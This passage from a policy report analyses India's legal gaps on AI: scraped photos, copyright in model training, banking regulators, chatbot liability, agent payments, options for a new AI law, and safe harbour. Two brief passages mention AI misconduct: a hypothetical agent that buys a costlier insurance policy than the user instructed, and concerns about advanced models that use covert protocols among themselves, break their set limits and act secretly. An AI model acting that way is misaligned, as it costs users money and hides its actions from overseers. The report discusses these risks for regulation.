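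Whether the exemption applies depends on who made the data public. If a student in Kochi posts her graduation photo on an open profile, a company may copy it to train a face-generating model without asking her. If her cousin posts the same photo, the exemption should not apply unless she arranged for the posting. A program that copies ten million photos cannot tell these cases apart. To comply, a company would have to leave out most pictures of people or find a way to ask the people in them, and it would be hard to catch companies that did neither.

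There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Search engines, archives and journalists all use material that people have published, and requiring them to get each person's consent would be unworkable. But someone who posted a holiday photo in 2015 expected friends and perhaps strangers to see it, and could hardly have foreseen a model that can put their face in a new video. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

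The DPDP Act also does little to compensate victims. Its penalties go to the state. When it takes full effect, it will repeal section 43A of the IT Act, which lets people claim compensation from companies that are careless with sensitive data. If a company unlawfully scraped a student's photo, the company could be fined and the student could receive nothing.

### Copyright and the training of models

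The news agency Asian News International (ANI) is suing OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over the use of its reports to train ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026 the court refused ANI's request for an interim order. According to Khaitan & Co, it refused because training on ANI's material could, on a preliminary view, fall within the copyright law's exception for private use and research, and because there was too little evidence that ChatGPT reproduced ANI's reports in substantially similar form.

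Nadkarni more firmly describes OpenAI's storage of the reports as "covered" by the exception. The more cautious account is safer to rely on, because a court deciding on interim relief assesses the case only provisionally and can change its mind after a full trial. The first of the court's two reasons is also open to argument. Section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act allows fair dealing for private or personal use, "including research". OpenAI can argue that a model learns from the reports without republishing them, and ANI can argue that selling subscriptions to millions of users is far from private study.

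If the final judgment agrees with the interim one, existing law will cover training on news reports, in the developers' favour. Publishers who object would then need Parliament to change the law.

The government has considered such a change without committing itself. In February 2024 a commerce minister told Parliament that copyright and patent law could handle AI without separate amendments. The commerce ministry's industry department later set up a committee on the question, which published the first part of a working paper on 8 December 2025. According to CMS, the paper proposed giving developers a blanket licence to train on copyrighted works and requiring them to pay royalties once they make money from the result. A central body would collect the royalties and pass them to the rights holders. CMS also reports that the paper recommended no amendments to the law, though it is hard to see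 how a compulsory scheme of this kind could work without one.

The second part was due in February 2026, but on 4 October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not yet prepared it. The delay matters more now than it did in the spring, because the committee's first paper would make developers pay for something that the Delhi High Court provisionally thinks they may do for free, and every month without a second paper strengthens the developers' position in negotiations with publishers.

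### What the financial regulators have done

The RBI and SEBI, the securities regulator, have done more than most Indian authorities to deal with AI, partly because they already supervise the companies concerned.

In early June 2026 the RBI told banks and other institutions to assess the gaps in their defences against cyberattacks that use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Each board had to approve the assessment and submit it by 30 June. Swaminathan Janakiraman, a deputy governor of the RBI, confirmed on 5 June that the RBI had issued advisories and that the regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. SEBI had issued an advisory on such tools on 5 May and set up a task force. On 25 May the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, published a blueprint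 advising organisations to fix critical weaknesses within hours.

Banks had less than four weeks to examine all their systems, so some of the assessments were probably superficial. All these measures give duties or advice only to organisations that might be attacked. The RBI can tell a bank to repair its software, but it has no supervisory power over a developer in California whose model found the flaw. Hindustan Times linked the delay of MeitY's consultation paper to global concern about AI and encryption, so the ministry may be looking at this gap too.

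The RBI's other step concerns mistakes by the banks' own systems. On 24 June it published draft guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a faulty calculation. The draft covers commercial banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies, among others. Khaitan & Co describe the main requirements:

- The board approves a framework for managing models, and the bank classifies each model by risk.
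- Someone independent validates every model, including those from outside suppliers.
- AI systems that make decisions need human oversight and a "kill switch".
- Customers must learn when they are dealing with AI and have the option of a human.

Under the draft, the bank would be accountable for a model's results, whoever built it. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model that gives low scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods, where most people belong to one caste. The bank could not simply blame the supplier. The validation might also reveal the pattern before many people were refused loans.

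It is less certain that the lender would have broken any rule on discrimination. Under an RBI code from 2003, lenders were not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion. A loan officer who rejected people for their caste would plainly have breached it. The model in this example uses only addresses and has no data on caste, so a supervisor would need a test for when using addresses amounts to caste discrimination. An applicant would also struggle to detect the pattern from a single refusal.

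Investors are in a stronger position than borrowers. AZB & Partners report that, since February 2025, SEBI's regulations have made the firms it regulates responsible for all consequences of the AI outputs they rely on, and liable to investors for them, whether the firms built the systems or bought them. This rule is already in force, whereas the RBI's guidance was published in June as a draft.

### False statements by chatbots

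If a chatbot wrongly tells users that a named doctor has lost her licence, the doctor could sue for defamation, which the law has dealt with for centuries. Criminal defamation is harder to apply because the offence requires someone who intended harm or had reason to expect it, and no one at the company may have known about the statement before a user read it. The civil claim raises the question of whether the company published the statement as its own, which depends partly on the unsettled status of chatbots under the IT Act.

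If the chatbot instead gives a user bad advice, such as a wrong dosage, the most obvious law to use is the Consumer Protection Act, 2019. Chambers says the Act can govern AI systems that count as a product or service from the customer's point of view. But it excludes free services, so a user who got the wrong dosage from the free version might have no consumer claim, even though a paying subscriber could complain of a defective service. This is one of the clearer gaps, since many people use chatbots without paying.

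Responsibility is easier to assign when a professional has relied on the chatbot. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders because they were based on precedents that AI had invented and attributed to the Supreme Court. It directed the Bar Council of India to form a committee on discipline for advocates who file such citations. Existing professional duties were enough to make the lawyers answerable, but they would not help a tenant who had asked a chatbot about an eviction notice and missed a deadline.

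### Payments by AI agents

Agentic AI, which carries out several steps with little human supervision, creates a harder problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a motor insurance policy costing ₹6,000, and the agent buys a different one for ₹40,000. No thief is involved, and the agent uses the correct card and password, which the user supplied.

Section 11 of the IT Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it came from a system programmed "by or on behalf of" that person to operate automatically. Parliament wrote this for arrangements such as standing orders, where the customer decides in advance what the system will do. The user in this example programmed nothing and only gave a company's product an instruction in ordinary language. A court could stretch the section to cover the purchase, but it is hard to predict whether one would.

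Banking rules also do not clearly cover payments made by AI agents. A 2017 RBI circular on unauthorised electronic payments made negligent customers, such as those who had shared their payment credentials, bear any losses that occurred before they reported the problem. It is unclear whether giving a password to an AI agent counts as sharing it, or whether a payment is "unauthorised" when the user authorised the agent but not the amount.

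Khaitan & Co describe an American case that suggests the user may be responsible for what an AI agent does. Amazon had accused Perplexity, an AI company, of letting its shopping assistant covertly enter customers' Amazon accounts. A federal appeals court held that the user, not the assistant, had accessed the site, because the assistant acted at the user's direction. The ruling concerned American computer-access laws and an assistant that did what its user wanted, so it is a poor guide to how Indian law would treat an agent that exceeds its instructions.

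### Five harms compared

| Harm | Law that applies | Who answers for it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a private person | IT Act and IT Rules; criminal law; privacy and personality rights | The maker, if the police find them; the platform, if it fails to act on a complaint | Weak enforcement of deadlines; no label on fakes made on a home computer; new copies after a court order |
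| A false statement by a chatbot | Defamation; consumer law for paid services | Probably the company, but the point is unsettled | Text is mostly outside the 2026 amendments; users of free services may have no consumer claim |
| Biased lending | RBI code on fair lending; draft guidance on model risk | The lender, to the RBI | The guidance was still a draft in June; no clear test for indirect bias; bias is hard for one applicant to detect |
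| Scraped personal photos | DPDP Act, fully from May 2027 | The company that collects them, unless the exemption applies | No protection for photos people posted themselves; no compensation under the Act |
| An agent's unauthorised payment | IT Act on automated messages; RBI rules on unauthorised payments | Possibly the user | No rule for an agent that has valid credentials but exceeds its instructions |

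A unified legal framework would help most with chatbots and agents, which raise the same uncertainty in every sector. It would help victims of deepfakes less, because rules to protect them already exist but need to be enforced. The RBI can address much of the lending problem by completing its guidance. Parliament put the photo exemption in the DPDP Act, so MeitY cannot remove it with an advisory or an amendment to the IT Rules.

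## Choosing between a new Act, amendments and voluntary guidelines

The gaps in Indian law do not all need the same remedy. For chatbots and AI agents, the government could rely on voluntary guidelines, make new rules under the IT Act, amend several existing Acts, or ask Parliament for a standalone law. Since June 2026, officials have said publicly that India may need a new law, but they have not decided what form it would take.

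### Four instruments compared

Guidelines are quick to produce. MeitY appointed Ravindran's committee in July 2025 and released the finished text four months later, although an earlier group had published a draft report in January. Guidelines can address anyone, including developers outside the IT Rules, and a ministry can rewrite them at any time. But nobody has to follow them, and MeitY acknowledged in its February 2026 summary of the Guidelines that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

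New rules under the IT Act have recently taken about as long. MeitY published draft rules on deepfakes in October 2025, and the final rules took effect on 20 February 2026. The government must lay such rules before both Houses of Parliament, which can change or annul them, but the rules apply in the meantime. Their main weakness is their limited reach. The 2026 amendments, for example, bind only intermediaries.

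Amendments to existing Acts have the same legal force as a new Act, and one bill can amend many Acts. The Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 changed 42 Acts, and Parliament passed the bill about eight months after its introduction. Most of those changes were small adjustments to penalties, though, and none required agreement on how to define an AI developer. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) reported in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, that MeitY was already considering an amendment to the IT Act in 2024. They judged that this would take less time than new legislation.

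A standalone law could cover any company Parliament chose and create new duties, penalties and a regulator, but it would probably be the slowest option. An expert committee gave the government a first draft of a data protection law in July 2018, and the resulting Act will not apply in full until May 2027. In 2023, MeitY published a blueprint for the Digital India Act, a proposed successor to the IT Act, that mentioned "regulation of high-risk AI systems". The project was still stalled in December 2025, as Singh reported in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (2025).

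| Instrument | Speed | Legal strength | Reach | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines | Months | None of their own | Anyone, by persuasion | Very easy |
| Rules under the IT Act | Months | Binding, if they stay within the Act | Mainly intermediaries | Easy, by a new notification |
| Amendments to several Acts | Probably a year or more | Full force of statute | Whoever each amended Act covers | Needs another bill |
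| Standalone law | Probably years until it fully applies | Full force of statute | Any company Parliament chooses | Needs another bill, except for details left to rules |

Parliament could keep a standalone law flexible by putting the duties and penalties in the Act and letting the government set thresholds, label formats and test methods by rule. The ministry could then update a test without a new bill, but it would also decide much of what companies have to do.

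### When rules go further than their Act

Parliament delegates the power to make rules to MeitY, so courts can strike down a rule that does not conform to its parent Act. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1985 in a case about import duty on newsprint. A judge checks whether a section of the Act authorises the rule, whether the rule serves that section's purpose, and whether it conflicts with the rest of the Act.

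A rule requiring every developer of a large model to test it for hacking ability before release could be challenged as going beyond the IT Act. The Act lets the government make rules to carry out its provisions and specifically mentions guidelines for intermediaries, but those guidelines are conditions for safe harbour. A developer that sells its model to banks may host nobody's content and need no safe harbour, so it could argue that the rule carries out nothing in the Act. MeitY might reply that hacking is an offence under the Act and that testing helps prevent it, but this reply would be weak because a power to punish hackers does not obviously include a power to decide which software may go on sale.

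The Bombay High Court has twice ruled against parts of the IT Rules, partly on the ground that they exceeded the IT Act. In August 2021 it suspended provisions that made online news publishers follow a code of ethics, because they appeared to go beyond the Act. In 2024, in the Kunal Kamra case, it found that the rule on false news about the government exceeded the Act and violated constitutional rights.

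MeitY may already be close to the limit of its legal powers. In the summer of 2026 it asked WhatsApp to delay the Indian launch of optional usernames until it had finished consulting, and asked why the feature should not attract action under section 79. Nadkarni reported questions about whether safe harbour was becoming a way to approve products before launch. If the government wants this power over AI models, it would be safer to get it from Parliament than to have a court decide whether the rule is lawful after companies have built their systems around it.

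### The Guidelines' principles and their plan for legislation

The Guidelines rest on seven principles:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, people will not adopt AI on a large scale.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** responsible innovation comes before caution, other things being equal.
- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
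- **Accountability:** responsibility depends on what a company does, the risk of harm and the precautions required of it.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get clear explanations, to the extent technically feasible.
- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should detect anomalies, limit harm and use resources sparingly.

A court could not enforce any of these principles as written. The phrase "to the extent technically feasible", for example, would let a company decide how much to explain. To turn the sixth principle into law, Parliament would have to specify what a bank must tell a rejected borrower and by when.

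Ravindran's committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", but limited this to the present stage and the current assessment of risks. It wanted amendments to existing laws, most importantly to the IT Act, which it thought should define the roles of developers, deployers and users. It also suggested changes to copyright law and a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus.

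Under the committee's action plan, the government would suggest amendments in the short term, make them in the medium term and draft new laws only in the long term. Voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matured, with sectoral regulators enforcing them.

The committee also described India's general approach as governing the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A new Act that only regulated uses would depart less from this approach than the broader rules that Aryan's officials expected in April on how the technology should function.

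### How the government changed its position

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026) attributes the reply to Vaishnaw himself. The government had not settled its policy, since the Digital India Act blueprint came out around the same time.

The March 2024 advisory, with its short-lived permission requirement, went much further than that reply. MeitY demanded immediate compliance, then retreated after sharp criticism. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence. Another official working on AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. Vaishnaw had by then proposed a "new AI law" on contracts between creators and publishers, so the idea predates 2026.

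By late 2025 the government's position was clearer. The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) reported that Krishnan told an industry meeting on 16 December, after the Guidelines came out in November, that he preferred to avoid new laws unless "absolutely necessary". Three days later Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage", where "horizontal" means covering every sector. The official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), attributes this view to the Guidelines and adds that it matches the government's overall approach.

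The first formal push towards a new law came from Parliament. On 30 March 2026 a cross-party committee on communications and IT, chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the ruling party, presented its report on AI. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), it recommended "exploring possibility of a comprehensive legislation to prevent misuse of AI". The committee was asking for a study, although several headlines, including one in Khaitan & Co's newsletter, reported a demand for a law. It made the recommendation even though MeitY had maintained that existing laws were sufficient, as Singh noted in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* (2026).

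The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology drew on less evidence than the length of its report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), suggests. All the witnesses listed in the introduction came from ministries and other public bodies. The committee also urged MeitY to hurry with draft rules on labelling deepfakes, although the final rules had been in force for five weeks when it adopted the report. It therefore recommended a study of new law without fully taking account of the rules already in force.

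The April report about AIGEG's plans came next, about seven weeks before any minister publicly abandoned the December position. Aryan's sources may have known that opinion was shifting, or they may have belonged to the part of the government that had wanted more regulation since at least 2024.

Vaishnaw made the change public in an interview with the news agency PTI in June, saying "there is a requirement for a new law". Nadkarni dates the interview to 11 June, but exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook* covered it on 10 June.

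Krishnan was more tentative on 3 July, when he said "We may need to make a new law" and that the time for AI regulation "is getting right" (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI* reported that India might need either a separate law or a regulatory framework. Six days later Krishnan announced that drafting would begin.

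By autumn the minister had dropped most of his caveats. On 8 October he said the time had come to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). On 23 October he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

The proposed legal framework does not strictly contradict the Guidelines, which allowed for a different assessment of the risks. But Ravindran's committee had put new laws at the end of a long plan. Eight months after publishing that plan, MeitY announced the drafting of the framework, before Parliament had made the amendments that were supposed to come first.

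### Why the position changed

Vaishnaw's stated reason in June was that the world of AI is very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. That was just as true in December 2025, so it does not explain the timing. EconoTimes observed that his October speech did not include what had prompted the change.

On 8 October he gave the consultation paper a more definite purpose, safety in the use of AI. IANS quoted him calling this "the most important point" and warning that people believe deepfakes and do wrong things as a result. Deepfakes are an odd justification for a new law, though, since Krishnan had said in July that existing law had managed to address them. The two statements are compatible if the minister thinks the IT Rules cover platforms but not the makers of deepfake tools, but he has not said so in his reported remarks.

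Cyber risk is partly a stated reason for the change. In his July remarks at a cybersecurity event, Krishnan said the rules on "AI and cybersecurity" had been adequate for initial concerns but might need additions. The more specific claim that frontier models caused the change is an inference, though it fits the dates well. Nadkarni reports that the RBI told banks in early June to assess their defences against such models, and Vaishnaw's interview followed within days. MeitY later mentioned advanced models, but as a reason for delaying its paper, not for wanting a law.

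The evidence for agentic AI as a reason is weaker still. Ravindran's committee warned in 2025 that autonomous agents might require a new approach to governance, and that advanced systems could use covert protocols among themselves. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper's report on the October speech, opens with worldwide concern about models that break the limits set for them and act secretly. But this is background from the newspaper, and the report does not quote the minister giving this reason.

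The choice of instrument depends on ministers' true reason for wanting a legal framework. Better enforcement and an amendment to the IT Rules could address most complaints about deepfakes on platforms. If ministers are worried about frontier models that find weaknesses in banking software, they need to impose duties on developers, which probably requires a statute. Amendments to the RBI's payment rules and the IT Act's section on automated messages could address agents that overspend a user's money.

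### The case for one law

Gaps in sector-by-sector regulation provide some of the best support for a single law. Regulators in every sector face the same questions about chatbots and agents, so it makes little sense for each to answer them separately. The RBI also cannot make a developer disclose a flaw to every other organisation using its model.

Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, thinks a central law may bring structure to a growing collection of principles, institutions, sector requirements and court decisions. Microsoft has gone further and advocated new laws for "highly capable AI foundation models", according to Mohanty and Sahu. Its president, Brad Smith, has said that no industry has ever successfully regulated itself entirely. Microsoft's support does not show that complying would be cheap for smaller companies, because Microsoft can afford lawyers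 and testing teams that a start-up in Pune cannot.

The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council, co-wrote a 2024 paper that calls AI a "complex adaptive system", in which many parts interact, so small changes can have large, unpredicted effects. The paper argues that regulators should therefore act before harm occurs, and proposes a specialist regulator. The research organisation NatStrat has published the essay on why India "urgently needs" a legal framework. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), a September opinion piece, calls for India to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

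Opponents reply that a single law for all AI would be too general to be useful. One scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that an omnibus law might lack the nuance and context that AI requires. Academics also worried that strict rules could cut off their access to AI systems for research on disasters and cybersecurity. Supporters can answer that a single Act could contain only the common definitions and duties and leave sector-specific matters to the regulators. This meets the first objection well, but meeting the second would require an explicit exemption for research.

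### The case for separate rules

A sectoral approach leaves decisions to the regulators who understand the harm. The same language model may summarise meeting notes or help to decide who gets a loan, and only the second use needs a regulator who knows about credit. The RBI and SEBI have also shown that they can issue instructions within weeks. Companies benefit from dealing with a regulator they already know. The UK asks existing regulators to apply five AI principles without creating explicit new legal obligations, and the law firm White & Case lists familiarity with the regulator as an advantage of that approach.

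Google has called for Indian regulation proportionate to risk and focused on "use cases". IBM has asked governments to recognise co-regulation, in which companies and the state share the work of setting and enforcing rules. No industry representative Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a standalone law. The leading academic on this side is Ravindran, whose committee preferred existing regulators and targeted amendments. Mohanty and Sahu similarly recommended in their work for Carnegie India that policymakers deal with individual issues such as deepfakes instead of regulating the underlying technology.

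The paper's evidence now deserves some caution because it comes from seventeen anonymous interviews and was published in November 2024. The company positions it quotes are at least that old, and any of the interviewees may have changed their minds since banks began preparing for attacks that use frontier models.

Supporters of one law reply that sectoral regulation can be inconsistent and leave gaps. White & Case point out that regulators may interpret the same principle differently, so a company that sells one product to a bank and a hospital could face conflicting demands. Some products, such as companion chatbots for teenagers, have no sectoral regulator. One activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI was another omission, and that it needed immediate intervention because it is more likely to affect people's legal rights.

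One scholar also called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies. This is partly true, but heavy regulation might also help those companies if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. How much a law helps established companies depends mainly on whom it exempts and how much compliance costs.

As supporters of sectoral regulation argue, it can address most of the known harms, and amendments would be enough for many of the rest. Parliament could define AI companies' roles in the IT Act, as Ravindran's committee wanted, without writing a new code for every use of AI. The argument for one law is stronger if the government wants developers to test powerful models before release, because no sectoral regulator could require all of them to do so. Parliament could create that duty in a short standalone law or a new chapter of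 the IT Act, and both would be equally binding.

### The European Union and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known cross-sector AI law. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone many of them until December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. India could have the same problem if Parliament required tests before anyone had agreed how to do them.

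Vaishnaw used to contrast India with such countries. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reported that, before India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, he criticised places that treat safety as a legal challenge, "believing a law will ensure safety". His position has changed less than his call for a law suggests. In October he still said that India needed a "techno-legal" solution, which combines regulation with technical tools such as deepfake detectors.

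South Korea's AI Basic Act may be a closer model for him, because it both promotes and regulates the industry. Since 22 January 2026, it has required companies to tell people when they are using generative AI, and has imposed extra duties for "high-impact" uses in fields such as healthcare and lending. Some large foreign providers must also appoint a local representative. A similar requirement in India would help it enforce a law against companies with no office in the country.

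The Korean government left much of the detail to a decree and promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so as of December 2026 there is little experience of how the penalties work. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which might worry a small start-up but would hardly influence a company that spends billions of dollars on its models.

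## Deciding which companies are covered and who pays for harm

Either a new Act or an amended IT Act would need to define the same terms. According to Aryan's April report, the framework was to apply to every company that operates in India or offers AI there. If the law used that wording, a court would have to work out what "company", "offers" and "AI" mean. "Company", for instance, leaves out universities, individual programmers and government departments.

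MeitY's Guidelines divide the people involved with an AI product into developers, deployers and users. In the Guidelines, Ravindran's committee admitted that regulators do not fully understand how these groups work together. Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka (2026) add data providers and integrators in *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, a report for the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Integrators are companies that build someone else's model into a product. The three reviewed eight Indian statutes and found no structured way of dividing responsibility among all these parties.

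The table below illustrates how each of the main terms could plausibly be worded. None of the wordings comes from a government draft.

| Term | Possible wording | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever trains an AI model | OpenAI; an Indian laboratory that trains its own model | A firm that builds a bought model into a product |
| Deployer | Any business that uses AI in its work | A bank with a chatbot; a tailor who writes bills with one | A government office |
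| Model | A program trained on data to produce text, images or sound | Language and image models of any size | Software that scores loan applicants |
| Chatbot | A service that converses with people in ordinary language | ChatGPT; an old customer-service bot with twenty fixed replies | An agent that shops without conversing |
| Open-weight release | Offering a model's trained parameters for download | The original developer; a student who uploads a copy | A company that runs the model and shows users only its answers |
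| Foreign company | Anyone abroad who offers AI services to people in India | A developer with Indian subscribers | A developer whose model reaches Indians only inside another company's product |

The line between developer and deployer is hardest to draw when a company alters a model. Suppose a firm in Pune takes a free model and trains it further on 3,000 hospital discharge notes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a firm generally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Pune firm would use far less than that. But if its training made the model more likely to recommend doses, the firm would have created that danger. An Indian law could make whoever changes a model responsible for the effects of the change, however little computing power it took.

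Open-weight models pose a different problem because the developer cannot recall or repair downloaded copies. Developers could meet a duty to test a model and publish the results before release, while they still control it. They could not meet a duty to prevent all later misuse, and imposing one would probably stop any developer with money to lose from releasing open weights. The law could instead place the later duties on whoever runs the model for others, which would leave only the user responsible for a copy on a home computer.

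### Companies abroad and companies that are small

Indian law already extends to foreign companies on paper. Section 75 of the IT Act covers offences and contraventions committed abroad if they involve a computer or network in India. The DPDP Act, once its main provisions apply, will cover processing of personal data abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A new law could copy either test. The IT Act's test is wider and might cover a developer that never sought Indian users.

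A company with no office in India has nobody there to receive a court summons and may have no assets there to seize. The IT Rules address this problem for large social networks by requiring them to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India. South Korea similarly requires AI providers to have a local representative.

India could also regulate foreign developers through their business customers in India. If Indian banks could use only models that come with test results, a developer in California would have to supply the results or lose the banks' business. This would not cover a foreign companion app that Indian teenagers download directly, so the law would also need to require consumer services to have a local representative.

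To exempt small start-ups, the drafter has to choose how to measure their size. A limit on turnover would exempt two founders whose free app has ten million users. A limit on users would exempt a company with only four customers, even if all four are banks. A limit on the computing power used in training would exempt most small models, including one that screens job applicants. An exemption for small models would also conflict with the scope in Aryan's report.

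The DPDP Act lets the government exempt start-ups from some of its duties, and an AI law could allow similar exemptions from audits and paperwork. Exempting start-ups from paying compensation would be harder to defend, because a patient who follows a wrong dosage is harmed just as much when the company that supplied it is small.

### How section 79 works

Many chatbot makers would like the safe harbour that social networks have under section 79 of the IT Act. A lawyer would go through the section in roughly this order:

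1. **Is the company an intermediary?** The IT Act's definition, which Mondaq's *AI governance guidelines* quotes, covers anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or provides a service with respect to it. Telephone companies and cyber cafes both count.
2. **Did the material come from someone else?** Subsection 1 protects an intermediary only for third-party information that it hosts or makes available.
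3. **Was the company passive?** Under subsection 2, it can show that it only provided access to a communication system. Alternatively, it can show that it did not start the transmission, choose who received it, or select or change its contents.
4. **Did it take due care?** This mostly means following the IT Rules.
5. **Did it forfeit the protection?** Under subsection 3, a company does so if it helped to bring about the unlawful act. It also does so if it failed to remove unlawful material promptly after learning of it. In 2015, in the Shreya Singhal case, the Supreme Court held that this knowledge must come from a court order or a government notice.

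The last step is controversial. ThePrint reported that X challenged the government's use of subsection 3 to get posts removed, arguing that officials must use the procedure for blocking orders under section 69A. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's petition in September 2025.

Ministers tend to describe the loss of protection as automatic. In a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the government said that intermediaries which break the IT Rules "lose their safe harbour protection" and become liable to prosecution. In practice, the question usually comes up when someone sues or prosecutes a company and it relies on section 79 as a defence. If the defence fails, for example because a network missed a deadline for removing a post, the other side still has to prove that the company broke some other law, such as the law on defamation.

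### Whether a chatbot qualifies

A chatbot that writes its own answers has trouble with the second and third steps. The user starts the exchange and receives the reply, so the company can argue that it neither started the exchange nor chose the recipient. But its model selects the words. It is also hard to name a third party who supplied those words, since the user supplied only a question and the people who wrote the training data wrote millions of other sentences.

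Qualifying as an intermediary would not help an AI company much. Mondaq's *India's AI governance regime* treats an AI credit-scoring platform as a potential intermediary, which can be argued because the platform handles other people's bank records. Section 79 might then protect the platform if one of those records were false, but it should not cover the score, which is the platform's own work.

At least one Indian court has considered whether ChatGPT is an intermediary. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in December 2025 because ChatGPT was leaving out IndiaMart's links while showing those of foreign competitors. The Calcutta High Court refused an interim order on 20 May 2026, according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). The court compared search engines to directories but said that ChatGPT generates new content. It provisionally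 classed ChatGPT as an "originator", the IT Act's term for someone who sends or generates an electronic message and is not an intermediary.

The order is a useful hint, but it carries little weight as a precedent. The court expressly left the final classification for trial, after technical and expert evidence. It also found that IndiaMart had no legal right to appear in ChatGPT's answers, which was enough to refuse IndiaMart's request however ChatGPT was classified.

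If the Calcutta view prevails, a chatbot maker classed as an originator would lose its claim to safe harbour, but it could argue that the 2026 duties on synthetic content no longer apply to it because they bind only intermediaries. MeitY therefore has a reason to want image generators and chatbots to count as intermediaries, even though that classification might help them avoid liability. Separate duties for AI services would remove this conflict.

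Manish Tewari, the member of Parliament for Chandigarh, asked the government whether generative AI tools and chatbots qualify as intermediaries. He also asked whether it would write separate rules to distinguish platforms that host other people's material from those that create their own, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) dates Prasada's written reply to 29 July 2026. He wrote that whether a tool qualifies "depends upon the nature of the service provided", the functions performed, and the Act and rules that apply. On separate rules, the government said only that it was consulting and that any new law would go through the usual legislative process.

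Prasada's first answer is legally defensible because one product can do several things. If a user of a chatbot uploads a defamatory letter and shares it through a public link, the company is storing someone else's words and has a fair claim to safe harbour. If the user asks for a translation, the company has changed the text, and its claim is weaker. If the chatbot invents an accusation that appears in no source, the claim is very weak. But a company needs to know its legal position before it launches a product, and neither report of Prasada's reply gives an example of a service that would qualify for safe harbour.

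Before generative AI, ThePrint explained, a company was either an intermediary or a publisher that answered for its own content. X can be both, because it carries its users' posts while its built-in chatbot, Grok, which came from the company that became X's parent, writes replies among them. When users misused Grok, MeitY called X's explanation "inadequate" and asked for details of the chatbot's architecture, data inputs and filters, according to the Supreme Court Observer. A ministry would probably not ask for such details from a company that only carries messages.

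An article on Mondaq suggests that a platform may remain an intermediary if it only hosts an AI tool that a third party independently develops, deploys and operates. This rule is sensible for an app store, but a corporate group could try to exploit it by moving its chatbot into a sister company and calling that company a third party. A drafter should therefore ask who controls the tool as well as who owns it.

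### The reports of July 2026

On 22 July, a week before Prasada's reply, Ashutosh Ojha reported in the Hindi edition of Business Standard that the government was considering changes to safe harbour for AI companies and to data rights. The new law might also set a broad risk framework for companies that launch AI services in India. Outlook Business, citing Business Standard, said the talks included liability for companies that develop advanced models.

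Digests for examination candidates, summarising an Indian Express article, report that MeitY had asked two private legal experts to draft rules on liability. SuperKalam's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes* says that the two are to draft "separate liability frameworks", which could mean one draft from each expert or a framework separate from the rules for social networks. Ease My Prep mentions the experts without the word "separate", and Vision IAS leaves them out of its summary. None of the digests names them. The commission is plausible, since a ministry unsure about liability might well want competing drafts, but the digests all depend on one newspaper report and so cannot confirm it.

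Ease My Prep says safe harbour fits AI models badly because they "editorialise" their responses and because it is hard to trace a response to a source. The Calcutta court had said something similar two months earlier.

Officials have said less on the record. On 8 October Vaishnaw said that technology companies must carry significant responsibility for preventing harm, according to the Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. That would be hard to reconcile with leaving users to bear the whole loss, but it is compatible with each of the main ways of dividing the loss among companies.

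### One false sentence and ₹10 lakh

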